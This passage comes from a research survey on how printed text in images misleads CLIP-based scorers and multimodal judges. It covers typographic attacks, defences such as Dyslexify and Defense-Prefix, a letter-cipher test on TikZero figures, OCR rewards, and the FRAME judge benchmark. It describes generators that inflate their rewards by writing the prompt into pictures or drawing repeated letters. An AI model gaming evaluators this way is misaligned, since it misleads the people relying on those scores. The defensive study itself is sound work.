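The selected data produced better models. Starting from 64 million LAION pairs, a ViT-B/32 reached 25.8% on ImageNet with T-MARS, compared with 20.4% without further filtering and 20.1% when trained on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP cosines. On a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0% and a standard CLIP filter 27.3%. Retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the reverse, improved slightly in the LAION experiment. The paper's DataComp results suggest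 a loss in retrieval, but that comparison is doubtful because the retrieval figures for the CLIP filter, the unfiltered pool and two simpler filters are each identical to their overall averages, which looks like a copying error.

A separate experiment supports keeping pictures like the wine bottle. Maini and colleagues added artificial image-caption pairs of each kind to a fixed training set. Pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. Pairs in which the picture matched the caption raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the text in the image also matched, was unrelated or was absent.

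T-MARS is therefore a good way to improve recognition, but it may not stop CLIP from matching words. The labelled bottles still reward a model for reading, since their text helps identify the caption. Maini and colleagues evaluated their models on ordinary recognition and retrieval tasks, so it is still unknown how much, if at all, T-MARS protects against misleading text.

### Removing the directions that encode spelling

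Retraining CLIP is expensive, and a scorer already tuned on human choices would need tuning again. Several groups have therefore tried to reduce the effect of text in models that are already trained.

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) first tested whether the image encoder's ability to read words is separate from its ability to recognize objects. The test compared photographs with pictures of class names on a blank background, without using the text encoder. The image encoder matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the right name out of 1,000, compared with 0.1% by chance, so it places some written words near the things they name. Given a picture of a string of random letters, CLIP also picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time. These strings have no meaning and presumably never appeared in training, so CLIP must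 have some ability to spell that does not depend on what a word means.

If spelling is partly separate, it may be possible to remove it. Materzyńska and colleagues learned a matrix W that turns CLIP's 512-number vectors into vectors of 256 numbers, and applied it to both images and text. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with random words or letters added. The training rewards W for keeping the lettered photograph close to the original photograph and its class name, and penalises it for keeping the photograph close to the added word. A further penalty,

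γ · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the strength, keeps the rows of W close to unit length and at right angles to each other. W then mostly discards some directions of the vector space and leaves distances along the others intact. This condition matters a lot. Without it, the same training left ImageNet accuracy at 12.9%.

On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, the matrix raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. It also cut accuracy at matching a photograph with the word printed on it, from 62.6% to 0.2% for real words. However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. A later test on ten ordinary datasets found a larger loss, from 61.6% to 49.5% on average and from 84% to 55% on pictures of food, which would outweigh the benefit in a scorer.

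### Changing the prompt instead of the picture

That later test comes from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), which leaves both encoders unchanged. The method trains a single artificial word, [DP], and puts it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP's text vector for "mouse" is close to its image vectors for both pictures of mice and pictures of the word "mouse". Adding [DP] should move the text vector away from pictures of the word while keeping it close to pictures of the animal.

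Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_defence + 3 · L_identity

The first loss is low when CLIP, using the class names with the prefix, recognises the object in a picture despite a wrong written label. The second loss measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's predicted probabilities for pictures without a written label. Without the second loss, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 55.4%.

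With both losses, the prefix raised average accuracy on three sets of photographs with real labels from 46.8% to 64.5%. On pictures with digitally added labels, it raised accuracy from 34.6% to 44.2%, but most of the damage remained. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.6 points, to 60.9%. Azuma and Matsui also compared the prefix with PAINT, a method that fine-tunes the image encoder and averages the new weights with the old. PAINT did better on the digital labels, at 49.9%, but worse on the real ones, at 55.0%.

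Adding the prefix to an image scorer's prompts doesn't require recomputing the image vectors. But a prompt usually names several things, and for "two hot air balloons on a beach", it isn't obvious whether the prefix should precede "balloons", "beach" or both. Azuma and Matsui found that putting it at the start of the sentence worked almost as well as putting it before the class name. This suggests putting it at the start of the prompt, but their sentences named only one class. The prefix also worked in an object detector whose image encoder had been fine-tuned from CLIP. It may be harder to use with PickScore, whose tuning could change the text encoder for which the prefix was made.

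### Attention heads that carry text

The projection and the prefix are both used without examining the inside of the image encoder. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the parts of the encoder that carry information about text.

A vision transformer starts with one vector for each patch of the picture and adds another, the *class token*, which gathers information from the patches. The final class token becomes CLIP's image vector. Each layer has several *attention heads* that do this gathering. A head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token itself, with all the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from the patches to the class token.

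To find where in the network information about written words appears, Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to name the object in the picture and one to name the word printed on it. Accuracy rose gradually for the object, but for the word it stayed low through the early layers, then jumped in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. The sudden jump suggests that a few components add most of the information about the word.

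They then printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text before. For each head and picture, they calculated

(attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

and added up the results. Most heads showed no special interest in the text, but a few in the later layers had very high totals.

Their method, Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest total to the lowest. It switches off one head at a time, so that the head adds nothing to the class token, and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without printed labels. The head stays off if accuracy improves on the pictures with printed labels. The search stops once accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

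In ViT-H/14, the type of encoder behind PickScore and HPSv2, the method switched off 24 of 384 attention heads. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with text labels on them rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83.7% to 83.4%. Across five model sizes, accuracy on photographs with real notes rose by 9 to 31 points. The largest loss on ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, when the ViT-L model classified types of aircraft.

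Hufe and colleagues also showed that these heads cause the errors. The more they shifted the heads' attention from the image patches to the class token, the less often CLIP answered with the printed word. Shifting attention back to the patches made CLIP give the printed word more often.

The method reduces reading accuracy much more. In a test where CLIP sees a photograph of a word and picks that word from a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. ViT-H can still read about half of the words, which also suggests that its repair is incomplete.

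A much simpler method did better on the attacks. Hufe and colleagues used OCR software to find text in each picture and blurred it before CLIP processed the image. This raised ViT-H's accuracy on the labelled pictures to 80.0%, compared with 75.3% for Dyslexify, and left ordinary accuracy essentially unchanged. Blurring beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes. However, it requires running OCR on every picture, while switching off heads adds no computation after the initial search. The difference hardly matters for a scorer that rates a few thousand images in an evaluation, but it could matter in training, where a reward model may score millions.

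### Newer searches for the same heads

Two studies from 2026 look for text-carrying heads in other ways. A head can attend to a patch of lettering and still pass on something else, such as the colour of the sign, so attention alone is an unreliable guide. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also take account of what the head passes on. They draw many random directions u in the space of a head's output. For each patch j they compute

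a_j · (v_j · u − o · u)

where a_j is the head's attention to the patch, v_j is the information it takes from the patch, and o is its total output. The result is positive when the patch contains more of u than the output does, so that more attention to it would strengthen u. Heads for which these positive values fall mainly on patches with text are the ones to switch off. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute for any of the five models tested.

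In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a small network to break each head's output into separate features, then collect the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. The pictures for a mallard feature look alike, while those for a text feature look different from one another and include product labels, book pages, engraved plaques and watermarks. Heads whose features group dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to carry text. This method needs no labels and no pictures with added words.

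The November study also makes the switch depend on the picture. It measures the size of a selected head's output, φ, and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for pictures without text. The head goes off only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where θ is a threshold that the researchers choose for each model. On pictures without text, most heads stay on.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading tags. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model added wrong words as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text.

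| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dissimilar pictures, heads always off | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Dissimilar pictures, heads off when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |

The quick search with random directions does best against text here. The November method does best on ordinary pictures, where it loses about 0.2 points instead of 1.0 if heads are switched off only when needed. Dyslexify's score on RTA-100 rises to 68.5 when its search uses more data, as in the original paper, so some of its disadvantage here comes from searching with less data.

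In the November study, Liu and colleagues also repeated a search for text heads with scrambled characters instead of real words. The ranking of heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and changed somewhat more in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. Switching them off may therefore also reduce the effect of garbled lettering, which is common in generated pictures.

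None of this carries over easily to multimodal judges. Dyslexify protects the class token, but models such as LLaVA also pass individual patch vectors to the language model, and those can still encode the words. In the study with random directions, Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads for every patch in seven recent multimodal models. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by at most 1.7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%.

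### Would a repaired CLIP be a better scorer?

The studies of altered encoders mostly test them as classifiers, on photographs that contain a wrong word. They do not compare the scores of a repaired PickScore or HPSv2 with human choices between generated pictures, or train a generator against either repaired scorer. The closest test is image generation guided by CLIP's cosine similarity. There, both Materzyńska's projection and the Defense-Prefix made the prompt's words less likely to appear as text in the picture, though some text-like marks remained.

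T-MARS covers the text in a picture before computing its CLIP cosine, which in effect gives a CLIPScore that ignores writing. Used as a filter, this score selected better training data than the ordinary cosine did. But a filter only has to sort existing pictures, so the result doesn't show that the score can predict which of two pictures a person would prefer, or withstand a generator that learns to draw lettering the text detector misses.

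A repair can also restore the right label without removing the score inflation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CLIP favors "a clock" over "a taxi" by 0.10 before the "taxi" note is added to the clock, and that the note raises the cosine with "a taxi" by 0.06 and lowers the cosine with "a clock" by 0.06. A repair that only shrinks the drop for "a clock" to 0.01 makes CLIP answer "clock" again, but a scorer given the prompt "a taxi" would still add 0.06 for the word. A test of scoring would therefore have to report the cosines themselves. In the November study, Liu and colleagues report them for two pictures, a boar with the word "cauliflower" and a melon with the word "pot", which is too few to estimate an average.

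When an image is supposed to include text, such as "OPEN" on the bakery door, a scorer that can't read will miss spelling mistakes, and blurring the text would remove what the scorer has to check. Splitting the work, as Cao and colleagues recommend, could help. A CLIP model with little ability to read would score the objects, and OCR software would compare the lettering with the words requested in the prompt. Copying the prompt into the sky above the one balloon would then raise neither score.

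## How much of a CLIP-based score can come from copied words, and how much should?

A scientific plot needs axis labels, so a scorer should give credit for the right ones. The same is true of a shop sign that the prompt asks for. Showing that text inflates a score therefore requires knowing how much of the score depends on text and how much of that dependence is justified. There is a good measurement of the first quantity for scientific figures, and a rough guide to the second.

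### A letter cipher for scientific figures

*TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) introduced systems that turn a caption into a program in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams and plots. A compiler then turns the program into a picture. The researchers tested these systems and several others on 1,000 captions. One measure was a CLIPScore computed with SigLIP vectors instead of CLIP vectors.

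They suspected that some systems scored well because they copied phrases from the caption into the figure. To check, they replaced every letter in the figures' visible text with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "accuracy" becomes "npphenpl". The shapes, the colours and the length of each word stay the same, but the words no longer match the caption. They then computed CLIPScore again and divided the new score by the old one. For GPT-4o and for TikZero, their main system, this gives

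GPT-4o: 13.32 / 31.79 = 0.42

TikZero: 7.23 / 10.05 = 0.72

GPT-4o loses 18.5 points and TikZero 2.8. The scores are average values multiplied by 100.

| System | CLIPScore | CLIPScore after the cipher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 24.9 | 12.2 | 49% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| IDEFICS 3, 8B | 14.3 | 4.9 | 34% |
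| TikZero, second version | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |

The two versions of TikZero differ only in the distance measure used in training. Both keep a large share of their score, probably because the part that writes the program never gets the caption as text and so has little chance to copy it. Instead, it works from vectors that resemble those of an image, which an added network produces from the caption. AutomaTikZ v2 does get the caption as text.

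Belouadi and colleagues also tried giving TikZero the caption both ways. In a fine-tuned version, adding the caption as text raised CLIPScore from 10.7 to 15.7, but the score after the cipher rose only from 6.5 to 8.7. More than half of the improvement depended on readable words. TikZero+ also gets the caption both ways, and was trained for longer.

The share kept only roughly measures what the drawing contributes. The cipher fills the figure with gibberish, which may itself lower the score, and it leaves numbers unchanged. It also scrambles labels that fit the caption without repeating it, so the lost share includes more than the effect of copied words.

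The percentages also don't carry over to other encoders. SigLIP's scores can fall almost to zero, and the weakest system in the study averaged 0.8. CLIP gives even mismatched pairs a clearly positive cosine, which is partly why painting out the text in the *Parrot Captions* experiment still left 88% of the original cosine.

### How the ranking changes

Before the cipher is applied, AutomaTikZ v2 leads the second version of TikZero by 15.8 to 10.6. Afterwards it trails by 8.0 to 8.2, a gap too small to show that TikZero is better, but the five-point lead is gone. Belouadi and colleagues conclude that string matching was the main reason for AutomaTikZ's higher score. The reversal is clearer for IDEFICS 3, a general-purpose chatbot, which starts about four points above both versions of TikZero and ends at least two points below them.

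GPT-4o stays on top, though its lead over TikZero shrinks from 21.7 points to 6.1.

Human annotators also compared figures from four systems for 100 of the test captions, picking the figure closest to each caption and the one furthest from it. A system's rating is the share of times its figure was picked as closest minus the share of times it was picked as furthest, so it runs from −1 to 1. In a second task, annotators used the same method to compare the figures with the original human-made figure instead of the caption.

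| System | Human rating against the caption | Human rating against the original figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| TikZero+ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| TikZero | −0.25 | −0.02 |

The human caption ratings put the four systems in the same order as CLIPScore does, both before and after the cipher, so copied words did not produce a wrong ranking for these four. They did exaggerate AutomaTikZ v2's lead over TikZero. On a scale where TikZero is 0 and GPT-4o is 100, AutomaTikZ v2 is at 26 by the original CLIPScore, 13 after the cipher and 11 by the caption ratings. The cipher moves TikZero+ slightly further from its caption rating of 43, from 65 to 70.

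AutomaTikZ v2 does worst when people compare the generated figures with the original. Its figures apparently contain more of the right text than TikZero's but look less like the original. A single caption-match score can't show that difference.

### How much copying is correct

Belouadi and colleagues applied the same cipher to the human-made figures, which kept 50.8% of their CLIPScore. The people who made these figures labeled an axis "accuracy" because it showed accuracy, and the caption used the word for the same reason, not to raise a score. About half of the score for a proper figure therefore depends on readable text, and a scorer that ignored text would miss a real link between the figure and its caption.

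This gives a baseline for the generated figures. If GPT-4o's score after the cipher, 13.3, were 50.8% of its full score, as in the human figures, the full score would be 26.2. The actual full score is 31.8, so about 5.6 points, or 18% of it, are above the baseline. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may copy captions too much and inflate its CLIPScore. The 18% estimate is much smaller than the 58% that the cipher removes, and it may still be too high, because a system that draws badly but labels correctly would also keep a low share of its score without having copied anything it shouldn't.

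A share near 50.8% isn't a sign of quality either. AutomaTikZ v2 matches the human share almost exactly, at 50.75%, but annotators rated it last against the original figures. An older version of AutomaTikZ keeps 75% of its CLIPScore, but that score was only 4.0 to begin with.

Scientific figures are an extreme case, since most pictures contain far less text. *Type-R* (2024) reports a similar disagreement for images such as posters. TextDiffuser, a generator designed to draw text, got higher CLIP scores than the paper's own method but lower GPT-based ratings. *Type-R* suggests that CLIP may give more weight to words than to objects, which would favour TextDiffuser's plain pictures of lettering, but it does not test this with a cipher or by removing the words.

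### When the prompt asks for text

If the prompt is "a bakery door with a sign that says OPEN", a good scorer has to check the spelling. CLIPScore is poorly suited to this because one vector has to represent the door, the street, the style and the letters, and a sign that reads "OPNE" may barely change that vector. In Noever and Miller Noever's tests, misspelled labels on a golf ball still misled CLIP, so misspelled words can count as matches.

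In *TypeScore*, Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the cosine with a direct comparison of strings. With the help of GPT-3.5, they wrote 118 prompts, each asking for a particular text in a particular style, with the texts averaging about 12 words. GPT-4o transcribes the text in the generated picture, with instructions not to correct mistakes and to put "@" for shapes that aren't letters. TypeScore is the average of three measures of how well the transcription matches the requested text, such as how many characters would have to change and how long a sequence of characters the two share.

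To compare TypeScore and CLIPScore with human judgment, Sampaio and colleagues showed judges pairs of pictures and asked which had the more accurate text. TypeScore picked the same picture as the judges in 71.1% of pairs and CLIPScore in 66.3%. For overall preference, the figures were 71.3% and 65.8%. CLIPScore is therefore still useful here, but they found that while it detects large differences between generators, it often misses smaller ones, such as that between DALL-E 3 and Ideogram.

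The paper also reports that TypeScore beats CLIPScore when a weaker model, LLaVA-NeXT, transcribes the text in the images. That result is hard to trust. CLIPScore doesn't use a transcription, so its agreement with the judges should stay at 66.3% when the transcribing model changes, but it is 38.4% in the second comparison. The two comparisons must count the pairs differently, and the paper doesn't explain how.

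Accurate text is also only one part of a good picture. Stable Diffusion 3 scored higher than DALL-E 3 on TypeScore, 0.80 against 0.74, but the judges preferred DALL-E 3 overall, with a preference score of 0.54 against 0.17.

The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on a machine to read the text accurately. Sampaio and colleagues had people transcribe 590 pictures and compared the machines' transcriptions with theirs, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average distance was 0.315 for GPT-4o and 0.650 for ordinary OCR software. OCR software tends to add stray characters, which lowers the image's score, while language models tend to correct typos, which raises it. For example, if a model reads "OPNE" as "OPEN", the misspelled sign receives a perfect score.

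### OCR-based rewards

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train generators. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used prompts of the form "A sign that says" followed by a text in quotation marks. Their reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters requested and N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the text in the picture into the requested text. "OPNE" needs two substitutions to become "OPEN", so its reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Training on 20,000 such prompts raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92%.

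The reward covers only the letters, so the rest of the picture can get worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, accuracy reached 93%, but the average ImageReward score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.58. With the penalty, that score rose to 0.95 instead.

OCR-based rewards differ in how they treat extra words. Taken literally, the formula above gives "OPEN ALL DAY" nothing, because removing the extra text takes eight deletions, twice the length of the requested word. *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives the full reward if the requested text appears anywhere within a piece of text in the image. This is sensible for a sign that also shows opening hours, but an image with the whole bakery prompt printed across the sky would also earn the full reward, since the prompt contains the word "OPEN". *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) subtracts a penalty for too much or too little text.

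In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), a plain OCR reward led the generator to draw many small copies of the requested letter. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty based on the number of characters the OCR software detected.

An image generator can also earn the reward by drawing letters that are malformed but still recognisable. *TextPecker* (2026) criticises OCR-based rewards for missing these flaws and adds a term for the proportion of malformed characters. The effect can be large for Chinese, where one misplaced stroke spoils a character. In *TextVerifier* (2026), training on a reward that only checked whether software could recognise the text raised character-shape accuracy from 0.812 to 0.822, while adding a term for shape raised it to 0.915.

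Developers usually combine OCR with a preference scorer. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) does so because its preference reward alone is not enough to prevent missing, repeated or malformed text, which may appear even in a plausible-looking picture. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) gives equal weight to OCR accuracy, PickScore, CLIPScore and a later version of HPSv2.

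An OCR reward doesn't cover the balloon prompt, because it needs a requested text to compare with and that prompt doesn't ask for any. *X-Omni* (2025), for example, applies its OCR reward only to prompts that request text. If the generator writes the prompt in the sky above the beach, the OCR reward has no effect, but a CLIP-based reward may still go up. Preventing this requires a separate term, such as the penalty for unwanted additions in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026).

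### A test that separates reading from matching

A scorer that reads properly and one that just matches words will both prefer the bakery door with "OPEN" on its sign. To tell them apart, a test needs prompts that request text and prompts that don't. For each prompt, take one picture and make four versions of it that differ only inside a rectangle:

- a blank box
- scrambled letters
- unrelated words of similar length
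- the prompt's words

The last version of the balloon picture has the whole prompt written in the sky, and the last version of the bakery picture has "OPEN" on the sign. The text keeps the same position, size, font and colour across the versions. The scorer then rates every version, and the untouched picture, against the original prompt.

| Difference in score | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Blank box minus untouched picture | Covering part of the picture |
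| Scrambled letters minus blank box | Anything that looks like writing |
| Unrelated words minus scrambled letters | Readable words in general |
| Prompt's words minus unrelated words | Words that match the prompt |

The last difference matters most, and it should be positive when the prompt asks for the text and about zero otherwise. Here are invented results for three scorers, in cosine similarity.

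| Scorer | Gain from matching words, text not requested | Gain from matching words, text requested |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and checks the request | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Matches any words | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cannot read | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A test with only balloons can't distinguish the first scorer from the one that can't read, and a test with only bakery doors can't distinguish the first two. Most research on typographic attacks uses only pictures with misleading text, so a scorer that can't read at all would get full marks.

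A fifth version of the bakery picture, with "bakery door" on the sign instead of "OPEN", makes the test stricter. Those words are also in the prompt, but as a description of the scene, not as text for the sign. A scorer that rewards them as much as "OPEN" is matching words. This comparison doesn't need two different groups of prompts.

Parts of this design already exist. For their November 2026 study of attention heads, Liu and colleagues prepared 2,500 pictures with no overlay, with words, with scrambled characters and with a non-text overlay of the same shape. They used these to check their method for finding text features, not to test a scorer. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) shows why the scrambled letters must not resemble anything in the prompt. The researchers printed the made-up word "zarp" and asked CLIP for the colour of the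 letters, with "zarp" as a possible answer. CLIP treated "zarp" as a colour, which shows that a string can produce a match even if it has no meaning.

The size of the lettering also needs to vary. *X-Omni* points out that HPSv2 works on 224 by 224 pixel images. Letters 40 pixels high in an image 1,024 pixels wide shrink to about 9 pixels, which may be too small for the encoder to read. A scorer that ignores small print could still respond to a large banner.

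Scorers also use different scales, so the gains aren't directly comparable. It is more useful to measure how often the one-balloon picture with the prompt printed on it beats a plain picture with both balloons. This rate means the same thing for every scorer, and the mistake it counts would mislead a leaderboard or a generator in training. People should judge the same pairs, because some may like a caption in the sky. Their choices would set the baseline, as the human-made figures did for TikZero.

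### PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor

No published study appears to have written words on pictures and reported how the scores changed for PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or the LAION aesthetic predictor, which are the four most widely used preference and aesthetic scorers.

The closest study is Xu (2026), *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, which audited all four scorers by editing skin tone and body shape within single pictures. On real photographs of faces, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor tended to score the unedited picture highest and to penalise changes in either direction. Making the same change in lightness outside the skin lowered scores by a similar amount. An edit can therefore lower a score just because it is an edit, so a test with text needs the blank box.

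Results on generated faces also did not carry over to real ones. The aesthetic predictor clearly favoured darker skin on generated faces, with an asymmetry of −0.211, but the asymmetry on photographs was +0.032. A test of text in images could be misleading in the same way if it used only generated pictures.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the aesthetic predictor on a much larger scale, but it compared the websites that high-scoring pictures came from and the words in their captions. Neither study shows how lettering affects a score.

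Without direct tests, the best guide is how each scorer works. PickScore and HPSv2 still compare the picture's vector with the prompt's, so copied words could raise their scores just as they can raise CLIPScore. The SCAM results for untuned encoders of the same type make this plausible, but they don't show whether the effect survives tuning or how large it is afterwards. If people often rejected pictures with garbled text, tuning may have made the scorers penalise lettering, which could offset some or all of the gain from matching words.

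Tuning on human choices doesn't seem to have made these scorers reliable at checking a picture's details against a prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* gave scorers one picture and two prompts, only one of them correct, so guessing would get 50% right. On one test of counting, PickScore got 52.8%, ImageReward 55.6% and HPSv2 56.2%. They did better on a second counting test, with 63% to 80%, but on a test of where objects are, all three were between 50% and 52%. If a missing balloon barely lowers the balloon picture's score, even a small gain from the printed prompt could outweigh that loss.

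Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether scorers give lower scores to images with visible defects such as distorted objects and duplicated limbs. Across 202 image pairs, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 66% of them, HPSv2 in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. The defects did not specifically involve text, so it is only a guess that these scorers would also fail to penalize a badly drawn caption.

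The effect of copied words on ImageReward's scores is harder to predict. Its BLIP model combines the features of the picture and the prompt before producing a score, so it can match printed words with the prompt. It could also have learned that a prompt about balloons doesn't call for writing, if its training comparisons included enough pictures with unrequested writing. The results for CLIP encoders can't show which of these happened.

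The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so words copied from it can't create a match and should have about the same effect on average as unrelated words. Lettering can still change the score, because the predictor works from CLIP's image vector and text moves that vector. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how people rated training pictures with similar vectors. Particular words might also matter. CLIP places some printed words near the things they name, so writing "sunset" on a dull photograph could conceivably raise its score slightly.

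## Do multimodal judges give higher scores to pictures that carry the prompt?

They usually do, but the size of the rise varies widely. In the main study, all nine judges gave higher average scores to pictures with the prompt written on them. The average rise ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A later study with different pictures found almost no rise for two of the same models.

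### How FRAME tests a judge

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark called FRAME (Fine-gRained Assessment of Multi-domain Evaluation). It has 500 prompts, each with one picture, split evenly among five domains: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes.

The benchmark needed many pictures that only partly match their prompts, because a picture that already earns full marks can't score any higher. For each prompt, the researchers drew concepts at random from lists. The lists for people cover occupation, number, shirt colour, background and action. GPT-4o turned the concepts into a prompt, such as one for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The researchers then changed some concepts, for instance to four flamingos in a tropical rainforest, and gave the changed prompt to the image generator DALL-E 3. FRAME pairs the resulting picture with the original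 prompt.

Two of the researchers rated how well the pictures matched their prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 across the domains. The average rating was 2.57, and 321 of the 500 pictures scored between 1 and 3.

Each judge then scored every picture before and after an edit. Three of the eight edits add text: the whole prompt, a single keyword such as "Cat", or the phrase "Reference Image". The others brighten the picture, change its midtones, add a black border, draw boxes around the main objects, or apply a beauty filter to faces. None of the edits adds a missing object or changes the background, so a reliable judge should give about the same score as before. The preprint by Hwang and colleagues covers eight judges, and the published version adds o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

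### Scores with and without the prompt

The table shows the average scores, with equal weight for each domain, and the smallest and largest percentage rise in any domain.

| Judge | Original picture | With the prompt written on it | Rise by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 4–7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.71 | 3–11% |
| o3 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 2–13% |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.53 | 7–44% |
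| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | 2.67 | 10–14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.76 | 6–13% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 2.16 | 39–110% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | 3.77 | 4–37% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | 4.68 | 5–44% |

Writing the prompt in the picture raised the average score in all 45 combinations of judge and domain. No other edit had such a consistent effect. GPT-4o's scores rose too, although it nearly always distinguished the object from the written word in the SCAM tests.

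The percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect because many of the original scores are low. GPT-4o gave the animal pictures an average of 0.67, so a gain of 0.05 points is 7.5%. GPT-4.1 gave the outdoor scenes an average of 2.81, so a gain of 0.11 points, more than twice as large, is only 4%. LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores rose by about 39% for both people and outdoor scenes, but the gain was 0.26 points for people and 1.13 for outdoor scenes.

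LLaVA-OneVision's average score rose by about 0.82 points, as much as LLaVA-1.5's, even though its percentages are much lower. It also had less room to gain. After the edit, it averaged 4.68 out of 5 on a set of pictures that people had mostly rated as poor or middling matches. Scores that high leave little room to separate good pictures from bad ones.

Hwang and colleagues describe indoor scenes and animals as the most sensitive domains, and suggest that complicated scenes make a judge easier to mislead. The score increases, measured in points, only partly support this. Scores from the six OpenAI and Qwen judges rose most on indoor scenes, by 0.25 points on average, and least on animals, by 0.08. Scores from the three LLaVA judges rose most on animals, by 1.08 points.

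FRAME has a human rating for every picture, but the study's results average over good and bad pictures together, so they don't show whether the printed prompt helps the worst pictures most. This is worth checking because the three multimodal models tested in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) scored the worst answers too high and the best too low, even though nobody tried to mislead them. If writing the prompt on a picture adds to such a tendency, it would hide the failures that an evaluation is supposed to find.

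### Is it the words, or any edit?

A judge's average score can also rise simply because the pictures were edited, whatever the edit adds. The next table compares adding the prompt with three edits that add no information about it. The figures are changes in points, averaged over the five domains.

| Judge | Prompt | "Reference Image" | Black border | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
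| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| o3 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.27 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.21 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.82 | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | +0.64 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.82 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.20 |

A black border raised GPT-4.1's scores nearly as much as the prompt did, and it raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores more. For o3, the text "Reference Image" had the same effect as the prompt. These three judges may be responding to almost any change. The LLaVA judges clearly respond to the prompt specifically, since it raised their scores about three to five times as much as the next strongest edit in the table. The prompt also raised scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL much more than the other three edits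 did.

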